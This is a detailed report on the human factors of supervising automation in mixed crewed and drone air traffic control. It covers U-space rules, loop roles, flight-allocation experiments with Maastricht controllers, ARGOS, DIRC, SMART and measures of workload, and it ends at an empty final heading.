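# Human factors of supervising automation in mixed air and drone traffic control

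## Controllers, drone traffic systems and the meaning of "in the loop" and "on the loop"

Air traffic control prevents collisions between aircraft and keeps traffic moving in controlled airspace, which includes the surroundings of most large airports and the main airline routes. Licensed controllers do most of this work themselves. They follow each flight, decide what it should do next and tell the pilot by radio. Drone operators now also want to use the low airspace near airports for deliveries and inspections, with too many flights for controllers to handle one at a time. *Human Interactions with Uncrewed Air Traffic Management* (Janisch, 2026), a doctoral dissertation from Delft, cites an optimistic forecast of 390,000 drones in Europe by 2035, almost eight times the forecast for the world's commercial aircraft fleet.

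Regulators and industry plan to manage drones through a drone traffic system, a set of software services that plan, authorise and reroute flights while people only supervise. Such a system is generally called UTM (uncrewed aircraft system traffic management), and the European Union calls its version U-space. Near an airport, airliners, training aircraft and ambulance helicopters all pass through the heights at which drones fly, so the controller who directs them may also have to supervise the software that directs the drones. Human factors research, the study of how people perform as part of technical systems, examines how this double job affects the controller's effort and understanding of the traffic, and whether the controller can still step in when the software gets something wrong.

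### What controllers do

A tower controller manages the runway and the control zone, the block of controlled airspace around the airport. Suppose an airliner pilot reports on final approach, the straight descent to the runway, while another airliner waits to depart. The controller looks out of the window and at the radar, judges that there is time for the departure, clears the waiting aircraft for take-off, watches it leave the ground and then clears the arrival to land. In the same two or three minutes, a helicopter pilot may ask to cross the zone while a student pilot flies circuits. The controller fits both between the airliners and listens as each pilot reads the instruction back.

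An en-route controller works from a radar display in a centre that may be hundreds of kilometres from the traffic. The task is mostly to spot conflicts in advance. If two aircraft at the same level are on course to pass three nautical miles apart in eight minutes, and the minimum separation in that airspace is five nautical miles, the controller turns one of them slightly or sends it to another level, then checks on the display that the pilot has complied. Between conflicts, the controller accepts flights from the neighbouring sector and passes others on.

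Both jobs depend on the controller's own plan for every flight. In *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, Barshi (2024), a NASA researcher who studies pilots and controllers, writes that controllers at a busy airport know exactly where every aircraft is and where they want it to go, and that they keep monitoring it until it gets there. Controllers also have less visible duties, which Janisch lists alongside preventing collisions. They pass flight information to pilots and raise the alarm when an aircraft is in trouble.

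### What a drone traffic system does instead

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) lets member states designate parts of their airspace as U-space, where drones may fly only with the support of U-space services. Certified companies, called U-space providers, supply these services, four of which are mandatory. Network identification transmits each drone's identity, position, height and speed throughout the flight. Geo-awareness gives drone operators the airspace restrictions in force, and a traffic information service gives them the positions of other aircraft nearby. The fourth service, flight authorisation, is the closest to what a controller does.

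No controller has to approve any step in the authorisation of a drone flight, from filing to later changes. Before each flight, the drone operator files the planned path with the provider, who accepts it only if it does not intersect, in space and time, any other authorised flight in the same U-space airspace. Special operations such as police or medical flights have priority, and requests of equal priority are processed in the order they arrive. When accepting a request, the provider also sets how far the drone may deviate from its plan. When the drone is ready, the operator asks the provider to activate the authorisation and may start once the provider confirms. From then on, the provider continuously checks the authorisation against new airspace restrictions and the information on crewed traffic that air traffic control units share, and changes or withdraws it if necessary.

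The main tool for keeping drones out of a place at short notice is the geofence, a volume of airspace that an authorised person can switch on to exclude them. If a geofence blocks a drone's route, the software has to find another path, hold the drone where it is or land it, depending on the mission. Janisch describes two flights near Rotterdam The Hague Airport under the same kind of restrictions. A drone on a medical delivery between two hospitals still has several alternative routes, but one photographing a railway line has to stay close to the track and must land early. A controller who does not know the mission will find the drone's response hard to predict, whereas a pilot who accepts an instruction normally does what the controller asked.

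The 2021 regulation requires the drone operator to act on the traffic information to avoid a collision. Janisch assumes a more mature system, in which the software sends flight instructions directly to the drone.

### Segregation, separation and a boundary that moves

Controllers use separation, keeping a minimum distance between aircraft in the same airspace. U-space relies on segregation, keeping groups of aircraft in different volumes of airspace. In principle, nobody then has to judge the distance between a particular drone and a particular airliner. According to Janisch, segregation is currently the only way to allow drone flights beyond the remote pilot's sight. The flight rules for crewed aircraft do not apply to such flights, and small drones do not have to meet aviation certification standards.

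A fixed division would work badly when the wind changes the runway in use, or when an ambulance helicopter has to fly low across the drone area. The regulation therefore provides for dynamic airspace reconfiguration, which temporarily changes the geographical limits of U-space airspace to accommodate short-term changes in crewed traffic. Where U-space airspace lies inside controlled airspace, the member state must ensure that this reconfiguration takes place, to keep drones segregated from crewed aircraft under air traffic control. A companion act, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/665* (2021), gives the job to the air traffic control unit, which moves the lateral and vertical limits and must notify the U-space providers in a timely way.

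In *AMC & GM to Part-ATS* (2022), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) advises control units to use this power only where crewed and uncrewed aircraft might collide, since it can force drones to change route or land. EASA also describes how a unit can close the drone airspace in stages. The unit can first lower the ceiling so that crewed aircraft pass above. If that is not enough, it can close one section down to the ground and, as a last step, all of it. Drones that lose their airspace fly to safety landing points, which their operators have to name when they request authorisation.

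Giving drone operators enough notice is the difficult part. EASA points to an industry standard for geofencing in which the operator receives a caution early enough to get out. The warning time is the distance to the boundary divided by the drone's ground speed, with a suggested minimum of two minutes. An airliner at 140 knots covers about 8.6 kilometres in that time, so a controller who wants the approach path clear of drones before the airliner gets there must act while it is at least that far away. The controller may not get that much warning of an emergency helicopter.

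Janisch stresses that controllers remain responsible for crewed aircraft and the drone traffic system for drones. But controllers now also manage the boundary between the two, which brings back some of the old separation problem. Aircraft on either side may be close together when a controller moves the boundary, and Janisch argues that whoever moves it must make sure the distance is safe. The controller then has to judge the distance between an aircraft they direct and one the software directs.

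Janisch's concept and EASA differ on which aircraft should have priority. In Janisch's concept, every drone gives way to every crewed aircraft, even when the drone is on a medical mission. EASA asks control units to give priority to special operations, which include medical flights under the European rules of the air, whether or not the aircraft has a crew. Under EASA's approach, a controller could have to weigh a hospital drone's need for the airspace against that of a training flight.

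### In, on and over the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of observing the traffic, deciding, acting and checking the result. A person in the loop makes or approves each control action before it takes effect. With a person on the loop, the automation acts by itself while the person monitors it and can intervene.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, defined three human roles in its 2023 concept of operations for urban air mobility, the planned transport of people and goods over cities in small, mostly electric aircraft. A human "within the loop" is always in direct control of the automation. A human "on the loop" actively monitors it and can take full control when necessary. A human "over the loop" monitors it only passively, and the automation prompts the human to step in when it cannot resolve a problem. The FAA wrote these definitions for aircraft and their pilots.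 In a 2020 overview of its own urban air mobility concept, NASA also applied the over-the-loop idea to air traffic management, for the stage when city air traffic has reached medium density.

Barshi regards being in the loop as easy for someone who knows the machine, and being out of the loop as easy for someone who doesn't need to care what the machine does. Being on the loop is awkward because the supervisor's only job is to make sure the automation does what its designers intended, yet they must be ready to intervene and keep the operation going if the automation fails.

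Researchers also use a finer scale. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do more or less of each. Their ten-point scale for choosing and acting runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the person. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. The line between in the loop and on the loop falls between these two levels. The term "degree of automation" combines stages and levels to describe how much of a task the machine does, from showing information to deciding and acting.

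European aviation has two official schemes of its own. The first is the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, part of the 2025 edition of the European ATM Master Plan, the EU's long-term programme for modernising air traffic management. Its levels describe the controller's role. The second comes from EASA, whose concept paper of March 2024 sorts AI systems into classes by how much authority they have. Matching the two by who decides and who acts gives a rough correspondence:

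| Who decides and who acts | Position of the person | SESAR Joint Undertaking | EASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation shows the feasible options; the person decides | In the loop | Level 1, enhanced decision-maker | Class 1A or 1B |
| Automation works out the best solution; the person can improve it and has the final say | In the loop | Level 2, director | Class 1B, or 2A if the system carries out the solution |
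| Automation handles the tasks or flights that the person assigns to it; the person oversees and can override | On the loop | Level 3, supervisor | Class 2A or 2B |
| Automation works alone within set limits and alerts the person when it nears them | Over the loop | Level 4, safeguarder | Class 3A |

None of these roles corresponds to EASA's class 3B, in which the system decides and acts without supervision. Level 3 in the Master Plan includes flight-based allocation, which assigns each flight entirely to either the automation or the controller.

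Accountability changes at a higher level of automation than control does. Throughout EASA's level 2, the human user remains accountable for the operation, including actions the system selected and carried out by itself. EASA wrote in 2024 that accountability at level 3, where the system has full authority, would need separate treatment. Draft guidance covering level 3 followed in June 2026, and EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) stated that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not a sufficient safeguard, and asked for a workable role with training, alerts and the means to override the system and recover.

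### A drone across the final approach

The medical flight in Janisch shows what these positions mean in a tower. The drone flies 120 metres above the ground from a hospital in The Hague to another in Rotterdam, and the direct line between them crosses the final approach to Rotterdam's single runway. An airliner on the usual three-degree descent passes through that height about 2.3 kilometres before touchdown. Suppose the drone and an airliner will reach the crossing at about the same moment.

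When the controller is in the loop, the drone crosses only if the controller decides it should. The controller notices the drone on the display, compares its progress with the airliner's and orders it to circle where it is. After the airliner lands, the controller looks for the next arrival, finds a gap and sends the drone across. This takes much the same work and attention as getting a helicopter across. The controller has one more aircraft to remember and two more instructions to give and check.

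When the controller is on the loop, the drone traffic system already has the airliner's position. The software finds that the two paths overlap and sends the drone on a longer route around the airport. The controller sees only a new line on the display and doesn't need to act if it looks right. But if the drone keeps heading for the approach, the controller has to notice that nothing has changed and work out whether the software is about to act. Otherwise, the controller can switch on a geofence or tell the airliner's pilot to break off the landing. A controller over the loop would not be following the drone and would learn of the problem from an alert.

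The European rules mix these positions. The control unit decides when the boundary of the drone airspace moves, so the controller is in the loop for that decision. The U-space provider then reroutes the drones without needing approval from the tower. The European Commission's regulation gives air traffic service providers access to drone positions and, where a member state requires the extra service, an alert when a drone deviates from its authorisation. This lets a controller watch the drones but does not require them to supervise the software's routing. Janisch designed a display that adds this supervisory role and the tools for it, and later tried it out with tower controllers.

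The on-the-loop version requires fewer instructions, but its workload may not be lower. Workload is the effort a person experiences in meeting the demands of a job, while task load is the demands themselves. Janisch notes that researchers have no agreed definition of workload and uses a definition similar to this one. Workload and task load can diverge, since an aircraft that needs no instructions may still need watching.

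Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. In the Rotterdam case, the controller has to see the drone, understand that the software has rerouted it and predict that it will be clear of the approach in time.

Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about the automation's state or about who is directing an aircraft. Barshi gives the example of Korean Air Lines flight 007, which a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983 after it had strayed off course. The pilots probably did not realise that their Boeing 747 had stayed in heading mode when it should have changed to navigation mode. A controller would make the same kind of mistake by believing that the software is holding a drone clear of the runway when it is waiting for a command from the tower.

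### Where things stand in late 2026

Higher levels of automation are still only planned for crewed traffic. The SESAR Joint Undertaking expects European air traffic management in 2030 to operate at level 0, which is below all the roles in the table. It is aiming for level 2 in 2035 and level 4 in certain phases of flight in 2045. If U-space spreads sooner, a tower could have highly automated drone traffic next to crewed traffic that its controllers still handle largely manually.

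US officials have ruled out giving the controller's job to software. In April 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said "Hell no" to the idea of AI replacing a controller and managing the airspace, in CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*. He repeated the point in September at the launch of the FAA's new planning software, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories).

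SMART began limited operations around Washington on 21 September. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that by 12 November it covered all 22 of the FAA's en-route centres, despite earlier concerns in Congress about testing and oversight. SMART advises traffic managers, who balance the flow of flights across regions and airports. Controllers in the en-route centres do not use it to separate aircraft. It combines some 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to forecast where demand will exceed capacity hours, days or weeks ahead. A typical remedy is to shift a flight by a few minutes before a bottleneck forms.

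People stay in the loop for these decisions. FAA staff review every recommendation, and the heads of local facilities can accept or reject SMART's scheduling suggestions, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*. The FAA also says that SMART cannot take control of an aircraft. In FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford says the tool gives traffic coordinators better data so that controllers can concentrate on safety and separation. The FAA addresses drone flights beyond the pilot's sight separately, in its Part 108 rulemaking.

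Duffy has promised that SMART will reduce stress on controllers. But their union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said in a statement that it had taken no part in designing, testing or implementing the software and could not yet say how it would affect controllers (WWNO, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, 2026).

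## Ways to divide the traffic between controller and automation

A controller and automation can divide traffic in three main ways. Function-based allocation gives the automation part of the work on every flight. Flight-based allocation gives it all the work on some flights and leaves the rest to the controller. Area-based allocation gives it every flight inside a block of airspace. U-space, with its segregated drone airspace, is area-based.

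*Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025), a Delft dissertation, examines these divisions for airliners at high altitude. It reports four experiments with en-route controllers from EUROCONTROL's Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which directs traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-west Germany.

### Sharing the work on every flight

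Suppose two airliners are on course to pass too close to each other in eight minutes. Controllers already have software that predicts such conflicts and warns them, but they resolve the conflicts themselves. Later versions would list turns and climbs that resolve the conflict. The next step would be for the software to pick one for the controller to approve, and the last would be for it to send the instruction unless the controller objects. Each upgrade applies to the whole sector at once, so the controller gradually moves from solving conflicts to watching the software solve them.

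Controllers can get used to such a system one function at a time, and engineers can begin with simple tasks, such as passing a flight on to the next sector. The six controllers in de Rooij's first experiment were open to automating that task and part of the routine, long-term planning, but they wanted to keep the short-term, tactical decisions.

De Rooij argues that this route ends in passive monitoring. The work becomes serial, meaning that a person must review everything the machine produces. To check a proposed solution properly, the controller must analyse the traffic again, which can take as long as finding a solution unaided. This resembles on-the-job training, where an experienced controller sits beside a trainee and reviews every decision. As the machine takes on more functions, the controller is left with monitoring and a few tasks that nobody could automate. This can lead to boredom,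 loss of skill and the out-of-the-loop problem, and then a sudden burst of work when the machine reaches its limits.

The argument is strongest at the upper end of the scale. De Rooij accepts that software can gather and analyse most of the information without harm if the controller still makes the decisions, and function-based allocation need not go further than that. The case against intermediate levels is also less clear than the argument requires. The dissertation itself cites a 2016 air traffic control experiment by Martin and colleagues in which full automation gave worse overall results than an intermediate level that involved both the person and the machine.

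### Giving the automation some of the flights

The alternative is to skip the middle levels of automation. De Rooij draws on the "cliff-edge" principle, proposed by Young and Stanton in 2023, that people should keep a function until a machine can perform it without them. For air traffic control as a whole, that would mean waiting decades, but a machine might manage the easiest flights much sooner and could take on more as it improves.

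When a flight approaches the sector, the controller or an algorithm decides whether the controller or the automation will handle it. If it goes to the automation, the software accepts it from the previous sector, steers it clear of other traffic, brings it to the right height and passes it to the next sector. The controller directs all the other flights as before. Both send instructions to the cockpit as text messages over data link, so neither has to wait for a free radio channel.

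Either the controller or the automation then directs each flight, and controllers get daily practice on the difficult ones. De Rooij calls this a parallel system because the two work side by side without one checking the other. The controller is in the loop for some aircraft and on the loop for others. But all the flights share the same airspace, so the controller still has to know where the automated flights are whenever they could meet the controller's own.

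### Giving the automation a sector

The controller and the automation interact least when each runs one of two adjacent sectors. The controller works as usual inside their own sector and deals with the automation only when flights cross the boundary. Neighbouring control units already limit problems at such boundaries through letters of agreement, which set standing rules for where and at what height flights cross.

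These rules reduce efficiency somewhat, because flights have to pass through agreed points and heights even when a better route exists. A controller who has not been involved in the automated sector is also poorly placed to help when the automation cannot handle a situation. De Rooij therefore describes a team whose members' work barely overlaps as potentially brittle.

With drones, the controller also has to move the boundary, so they cannot ignore what happens on the other side. Switching on geofences around an airport divides the traffic in the same way, on a smaller scale.

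### What six controllers chose

In de Rooij's first experiment, six controllers could divide the traffic between themselves and the automation as they liked, and move flights back and forth at any time. Each worked for 90 minutes on the same simulated traffic in two combined sectors over the Netherlands and Germany. The scenario had 104 flights, with 15 to 30 in the airspace at a time. As a flight approached, a green label suggested that the controller keep it and a blue one suggested giving it to the automation, but the controllers could ignore these suggestions. Each controller's colours followed a different rule. For two controllers, the colour depended on how far the flight had to climb or descend, and for another two on which sector it entered first. The fifth saw only green labels and the sixth only blue.

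Most controllers ignored the colours. On average, they left the automation in charge for 78% of the flight time. Only one controller, whose colours assigned one of the two sectors to the automation, made a real effort to follow the suggestions.

Even so, the controllers issued 51% of all instructions. The automation could change a flight's height but could not give it a shortcut, so controllers would take a flight, send it straight towards its exit point and hand it back. In 116 cases they kept the flight for a minute or less. Flight-based allocation is supposed to avoid this kind of supervising and correcting, which may explain why workload ratings did not fall as controllers delegated more.

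In *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (De Rooij, Tisza and Borst, 2024), all six controllers wanted people to handle complex climbs and descents, and they strongly preferred to delegate flights that simply cross the sector. Division by area was the least popular rule. Three controllers rejected it outright because they thought the choice should depend on the situation. Two saw some use for it, for instance when one sector is busy, and one did not comment. The dissertation's summary calls the three who rejected it a majority, although they were half the group. This is weak evidence against dividing traffic by area, because only two of the six had received area-based suggestions, and one of those two saw some use for the rule.

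All six controllers in the experiment also told de Rooij that they paid less attention to the blue flights, which they had delegated to the automation, although they knew they were still responsible for them. One was surprised by a conflict alert between a green flight and a blue one because he had missed the blue flight coming out of "a sea of blue aircraft". Another delegated almost everything and, after about an hour, began redirecting flights by hand to test the automation, and de Rooij suspects that this controller was bored.

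### Working out which flights are difficult

The suggestions in the first experiment did not account for whether flights would get in each other's way. To find a better rule, de Rooij asked 15 controllers, five from each of three groups of Maastricht sectors, to judge individual flights. Each controller saw 36 still radar pictures of familiar airspace. The background traffic stayed the same from picture to picture, while the position and destination of one highlighted flight changed. The controllers marked every other flight that mattered for guiding the highlighted one, then rated the complexity of the task from 0 to 100.

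The controllers marked 10% of the flights they saw. In each group, all five controllers agreed on whether to mark a flight in 84 to 88% of cases, and de Rooij concludes that an allocation algorithm may not need tailoring to individual controllers. Most of this agreement, however, was on flights that plainly did not matter. All five controllers in a group marked only 89 of the 217 flights that at least three of them marked.

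How close the two flights would come mattered most, followed by whether they would pass through the same heights. A statistical model trained on such features found 79 of the 89 flights that all five controllers had marked. A second model was much worse at predicting the complexity ratings, explaining only about 16% of the variation for controllers whose answers it had not seen. An algorithm is therefore much better at identifying which flights will interact than at predicting how difficult a controller will find them.

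### When a controller's flight meets a machine's

A mixed conflict is between a flight the controller directs and one the automation directs. It is awkward because neither the controller nor the automation has the other's plan, and the controller may not have looked at the automated flight for some time.

De Rooij simulated the worst case, in which the controller has not seen the automated flights beforehand. Ten controllers first dealt with a still picture that contained only their own flights, and then one or two automated flights appeared. Controllers took longer to judge whether there was a conflict when more new flights appeared, but the total number of flights made little difference. Because the automated flights were also the only new ones, the delay may come from their novelty rather than from who directed them. A controller who had glanced at them every few minutes would probably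 have needed less time.

Somebody also has to resolve the conflict. If the controller always does it, they must either work around an aircraft they do not direct or hand their own flight to the automation so that it directs both. If the automation proposes a solution, the controller must again check proposals. If the automation resolves the conflict alone, it and the controller may keep reacting to each other's moves. De Rooij recommends that the automation act when there is a straightforward solution using one of its own flights, and that controllers be able to reserve particular conflicts for themselves.

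In the final experiment, for example, the automation controlled the flights descending towards Amsterdam, while the controller handled a westbound flight whose route crossed theirs. Under the letter of agreement, Amsterdam arrivals must descend to about 25,000 feet by ten miles before their exit point near the Dutch border. De Rooij's automation did not have this rule. It brought the arrivals down as late as possible, aiming to reach that height only at the exit point, which put them in the way of the westbound flight.

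The simplest solution would have been to start the automated flight's descent a little earlier. But the controllers could neither take over an automated flight nor ask the automation to descend it, so they had to turn their own aircraft. Six of the 14 controllers steered their aircraft around the area in good time. The other eight got a short-term conflict alert, which goes off when software predicts a loss of separation within two minutes. When the controllers handled the Amsterdam arrivals themselves, they brought them down earlier and the alert never went off.

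### Keeping flights that interact together

This happened during a comparison of two rules for dividing the traffic. All 14 participants were licensed for Maastricht's Brussels sectors. Each worked through the same 25 minutes of traffic twice, once under each rule, with seven participants starting on each. De Rooij had taken the traffic from recordings of a Saturday in September 2023. Both rules gave the automation about half of the flights, and this time the controllers could not change the allocation.

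The flow-based rule gave the automation all flights that had to change height by less than 5,000 feet, plus all arrivals and departures at Amsterdam. For the interaction-based rule, de Rooij ran the traffic through a fast simulation in which nobody resolved any conflicts. If the software predicted up to eight minutes ahead that two flights would come within ten nautical miles of each other at similar heights, both were assigned to the controller or both to the automation.

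The interaction-based rule gave the controllers fewer mixed conflicts to think about. Maastricht's controllers have a tool that predicts how close two flights will come. They used it on about the same number of pairs under both rules. Under the flow-based rule most of those pairs were mixed, while under the interaction-based rule the controllers checked more pairs in which both flights were their own. Nine of the 14 controllers preferred the interaction-based rule, two preferred the flow-based one and three had no preference.

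Other benefits are harder to establish:

| Measure | Flow-based rule | Interaction-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers who got a short-term conflict alert | 8 of 14 | None |
| Height instructions per controller in the first 20 minutes | 33 | 41 |
| Controllers whose traffic flew the shorter total distance | 5 | 9 |
| Controller's share of the flights in the last five minutes | 63% | 46% |

The distances differed by only a few nautical miles out of about 13,400. Workload ratings differed significantly only in the last five minutes, when the flow-based rule happened to leave the controllers with many more flights. De Rooij therefore accepts the workload benefit only conditionally. The alerts occurred mainly because the automation lacked the rule about Amsterdam arrivals. With better-informed automation, the flow-based rule might have done nearly as well.

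This result is also of limited use for drones. In the simulated Brussels sectors, either the controller or the automation could direct any airliner, so an algorithm could assign two converging flights to the same one. Near an airport, who directs an aircraft depends on its type, so every conflict between a drone and a crewed aircraft is mixed. The remaining options are a boundary that keeps them apart or a rule about which gives way. Under Janisch's rule that drones always give way, the automation resolves mixed conflicts by moving its own aircraft.

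### How much watching remains

The experiments support the first half of de Rooij's case, that flight-based allocation can keep controllers busy with real control work. In the final experiment, controllers issued more than 60 instructions each in 20 minutes while the automation handled about half of the traffic. But this depended on the allocation being fixed. In the first experiment, where controllers could delegate as much as they liked, some kept very little work for themselves. De Rooij suggests setting a minimum for the controller's share. Controllers would then have to take some easy flights to stay involved, which reduces the benefit.

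The second half of the case is that controllers no longer need to supervise the automated flights. De Rooij assumed that the automation never fails, so the experiments could not show how safe it is to stop supervising them. An unplanned event in the final experiment suggests that it might be unsafe. During the flow-based run, an automated flight did not make a climb that the automation had instructed, and a yellow warning appeared in its label. Most controllers were surprised and could not immediately tell whether the automation, the pilot or the simulator was at fault.

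De Rooij expected controllers to look less at automated flights under the interaction-based rule and counted this as an advantage. The eye-tracking results were inconclusive on that point, although the controllers' gaze did follow their own flights more closely. If automated flights can go wrong, a controller who looks at them less is also less likely to notice when they do.

None of the experiments compared flight-based allocation with function-based automation on the same traffic, so the claim that flight-based allocation leaves controllers less passive rests on older research on monitoring and on reasoning about how the work would change. The longest run lasted about an hour and a half, but boredom can take longer to appear, and loss of skill takes longer still. De Rooij calls for studies that last several days, provide more training, and include weather, pilot requests and system failures.

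Flight-based allocation does change how controllers monitor the automation. They have to follow the automated flights that could meet their own, but they do not have to check every decision the automation makes. In a sector where half the traffic crosses the other half, they could have to follow most of the automated flights.

### ARGOS, Maastricht's plan

Maastricht's plan, called ARGOS (ATC Real Groundbreaking Operational System), uses all three divisions. Hendrickx's *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC* describes two paths to full automation. In the first, automation gradually takes over more functions everywhere, which inevitably leads to a stage where people monitor highly automated decisions. The second starts with full automation in a limited environment and then extends it. Maastricht chose the second path. Hendrickx, who heads the centre's development work,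 wants to automate the routine work so that controllers can concentrate on the challenging part.

The plan for ARGOS still starts by dividing functions. At level 1, as de Rooij describes it, ARGOS suggests a plan for every flight, and the controller approves it, rejects it or asks for another. At level 2, an algorithm assigns some flights to ARGOS, which handles them by itself, while the controller directs the rest and can take any flight back. At level 3, ARGOS runs a whole sector of simple traffic and alerts the controller to any flight it can't handle, and the controller then monitors the situation or takes the flight back. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* gives night traffic as an example of when the system might act alone.

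At level 2, ARGOS would still suggest plans for the flights that the controller directs. De Rooij objects that this brings back the serial checking that the chosen path was meant to avoid. He prefers tools that show controllers which instructions are safe and let them choose.

The automated plans have to leave more distance between aircraft the further ahead they extend, to allow for uncertainty. Hendrickx lists a minimum of five nautical miles for current positions, six for positions one minute ahead and eight for positions eight minutes ahead. He also expects legal liability to shift from controllers towards the organisations that run the system and the companies that make it.

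ARGOS was still under development in May 2025, when de Rooij's dissertation appeared, but controllers were already using some parts of it. Since 2020, their menus have used colour to mark the flight levels that other aircraft occupy. In 2024, Maastricht added LORD, which displays the combinations of heading and height that will stay free of conflicts for the next eight minutes. Controllers still make the decisions when using either tool. EUROCONTROL's factsheet describes a future system that can propose the best solution and carry it out without the controller.

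### DIRC, the digital controller

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has instead studied cooperation between people and AI in aviation. Its LOKI project ran from April 2022 to March 2026, according to Bruder (2024), in *LOKI*. The partners included Austro Control, the Austrian air traffic control provider, and a research company of its German counterpart, DFS. The project was to produce guidelines and prototypes for trustworthy cooperation, according to DLR's project page, *LOKI*.

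One of the prototypes is DIRC, the Digital Interactive Reliable Controller. It can do certain tasks on its own, and it coordinates with the human controller over who does what. This makes it closer to function-based allocation than to de Rooij's scheme, although the division of tasks can change during the work. DLR wants DIRC to let one person run a sector. At Maastricht, an en-route sector normally has two controllers, one talking to the pilots and one coordinating with the neighbouring sectors.

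In simulations, human and digital controllers together handled up to 25% more traffic than a sector's current maximum, according to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit*. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* reports that the result came from validation exercises in which European controllers handled up to 125% of the sector's declared capacity "safely and efficiently".

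The figure is a maximum, and it compares a simulation with an operational limit, which can be misleading. In de Rooij's final experiment, up to 35 flights were in the airspace at once, 46% more than the 24 that a controller in the combined Brussels sectors may normally handle at peak moments. De Rooij did not present this as a gain in capacity. The traffic was deliberately heavy because the simulation left out radio calls and coordination with other sectors, which take up much of a controller's time. Measuring how much DIRC adds would require testing how much traffic the same controllers can handle in the same simulator without it.

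## Workload when drones are added to a controller's traffic

How many aircraft one controller can handle depends on how much work each aircraft brings and how the controller copes with it. Task load is the work an observer can count, such as radio calls, conflicts and flights to hand over. Workload also depends on the person. Ten aircraft take less effort for a controller who knows the sector than for one who is new to it. Controllers also adapt to how busy they are. They offer pilots shortcuts when they have time, and when they are busy, they keep flights on the standard routes and deal with the most urgent conflict first. Task load can therefore rise for a while before workload does, and workload may then climb steeply because the controller has no optional work left to drop.

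### Why workload limits the number of aircraft

In crewed traffic, only the controller knows where every aircraft in the sector is and which restrictions apply, so pilots need the controller's approval for each turn, climb or change of speed. Kopardekar, in *Enabling Large-scale Beyond Visual Line of Sight Small Drone Operations*, calls this management by permission. The controller's time therefore limits how much traffic the sector can handle.

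Each sector in a US en-route centre has a threshold of 18 aircraft, give or take three, called the Monitor Alert Parameter. Supervisors compare it with the number of aircraft expected an hour or more ahead, which leaves time to add staff or slow the traffic.

The number of aircraft is easy to monitor but predicts workload poorly. Eighteen airliners in line along one route may be less work than ten that converge while climbing and descending. Kopardekar describes a study in which controllers and supervisors from four US en-route centres rated replays of recorded traffic. Using 6,480 data points, the researchers compared the aircraft count with a model built from 52 measures, such as the number of climbing aircraft and how close the conflicts were. In the best case, the model explained 84% of the variation in the ratings and the count explained 63%. In the worst case, the model explained 32%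 and the count 13%, so even a detailed description of the traffic can leave most of the variation unexplained.

Kopardekar, a NASA researcher who worked on UTM from its start in 2013, concluded that management by permission would not work for small drones. Crewed traffic in the United States has peaked at about 7,000 aircraft at a time, and he expected roughly ten times as many drones. UTM instead uses management by exception, in which drone operators share their plans digitally and people step in only when something goes wrong. The controller's workload then depends more on how many drones need attention at once than on how many are flying.

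### Ratings, questionnaires and sensors

The Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA) prompts controllers every few minutes while they work to rate their workload from one (underused) to five (excessively busy). The ratings show roughly when workload rises, but the scale is coarse, each prompt interrupts the work, and a peak that lasts a minute can fall between two prompts. A low score isn't necessarily good, since underused controllers may have trouble paying attention.

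The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire that participants fill in at the end of a run. It covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Despite its name, it measures what this report calls workload. It can show why a run was hard, such as time pressure rather than frustration, but it relies on memory and gives one set of ratings for the whole run. Someone who had 28 quiet minutes and two frantic ones has to decide how much weight to give the frantic ones.

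Physiological measures, such as heart rate or pupil size, can be recorded continuously without asking the controller questions. But the sensors can get in the controller's way, and researchers have to calibrate the equipment and filter out noise. Heart rate also responds to things other than workload, such as movement. In his doctoral research, Kopardekar looked for signs of workload in controllers' speech, which requires no extra sensors. He found a link between workload and speaking rate in some cases, but analysing all radio calls in real time was impractical then.

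Studies that used different workload scales are hard to compare because a score on one scale, such as an ISA score of three, cannot be converted into a score on another, such as NASA-TLX.

### Occupancy, a simple calculation

Task load is easier to put in figures. Occupancy is the share of a period that the controller's tasks take up:

occupancy = time taken by all tasks ÷ time available

In a hypothetical example, a controller handles ten aircraft for ten minutes, and each aircraft needs three actions of ten seconds. These actions take 10 × 3 × 10 = 300 seconds of the 600 available, an occupancy of 50%. If the controller also has to intervene 12 times with drones, for ten seconds each time, that adds 120 seconds and raises occupancy to 70%.

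EUROCONTROL's Capacity Analyser (CAPAN) works on the same principle. It gives each type of event, such as a handover or a change of height, a typical duration based on everyday operations, then adds up the durations.

The simple version leaves out monitoring. Glancing at each of 20 drones for one second every minute would take up another third of the controller's time, even with no interventions. CAPAN allows for some monitoring, but the time needed to monitor a normally flying drone depends on how far the controller trusts the software. The formula also leaves out the effort of switching between tasks. After dealing with a drone, the controller has to remember which airliner was next and the plan for it.

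Occupancy, the share of a controller's time spent on tasks, does not measure how long tasks wait when several arise together. If ten-second tasks arise at random and the controller handles them one at a time, queueing theory gives an average wait of 5 seconds at 50% occupancy, about 12 seconds at 70% and 45 seconds at 90%. A 45-second delay could matter on final approach, even though the controller is still free a tenth of the time.

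### Lower averages, sharper peaks

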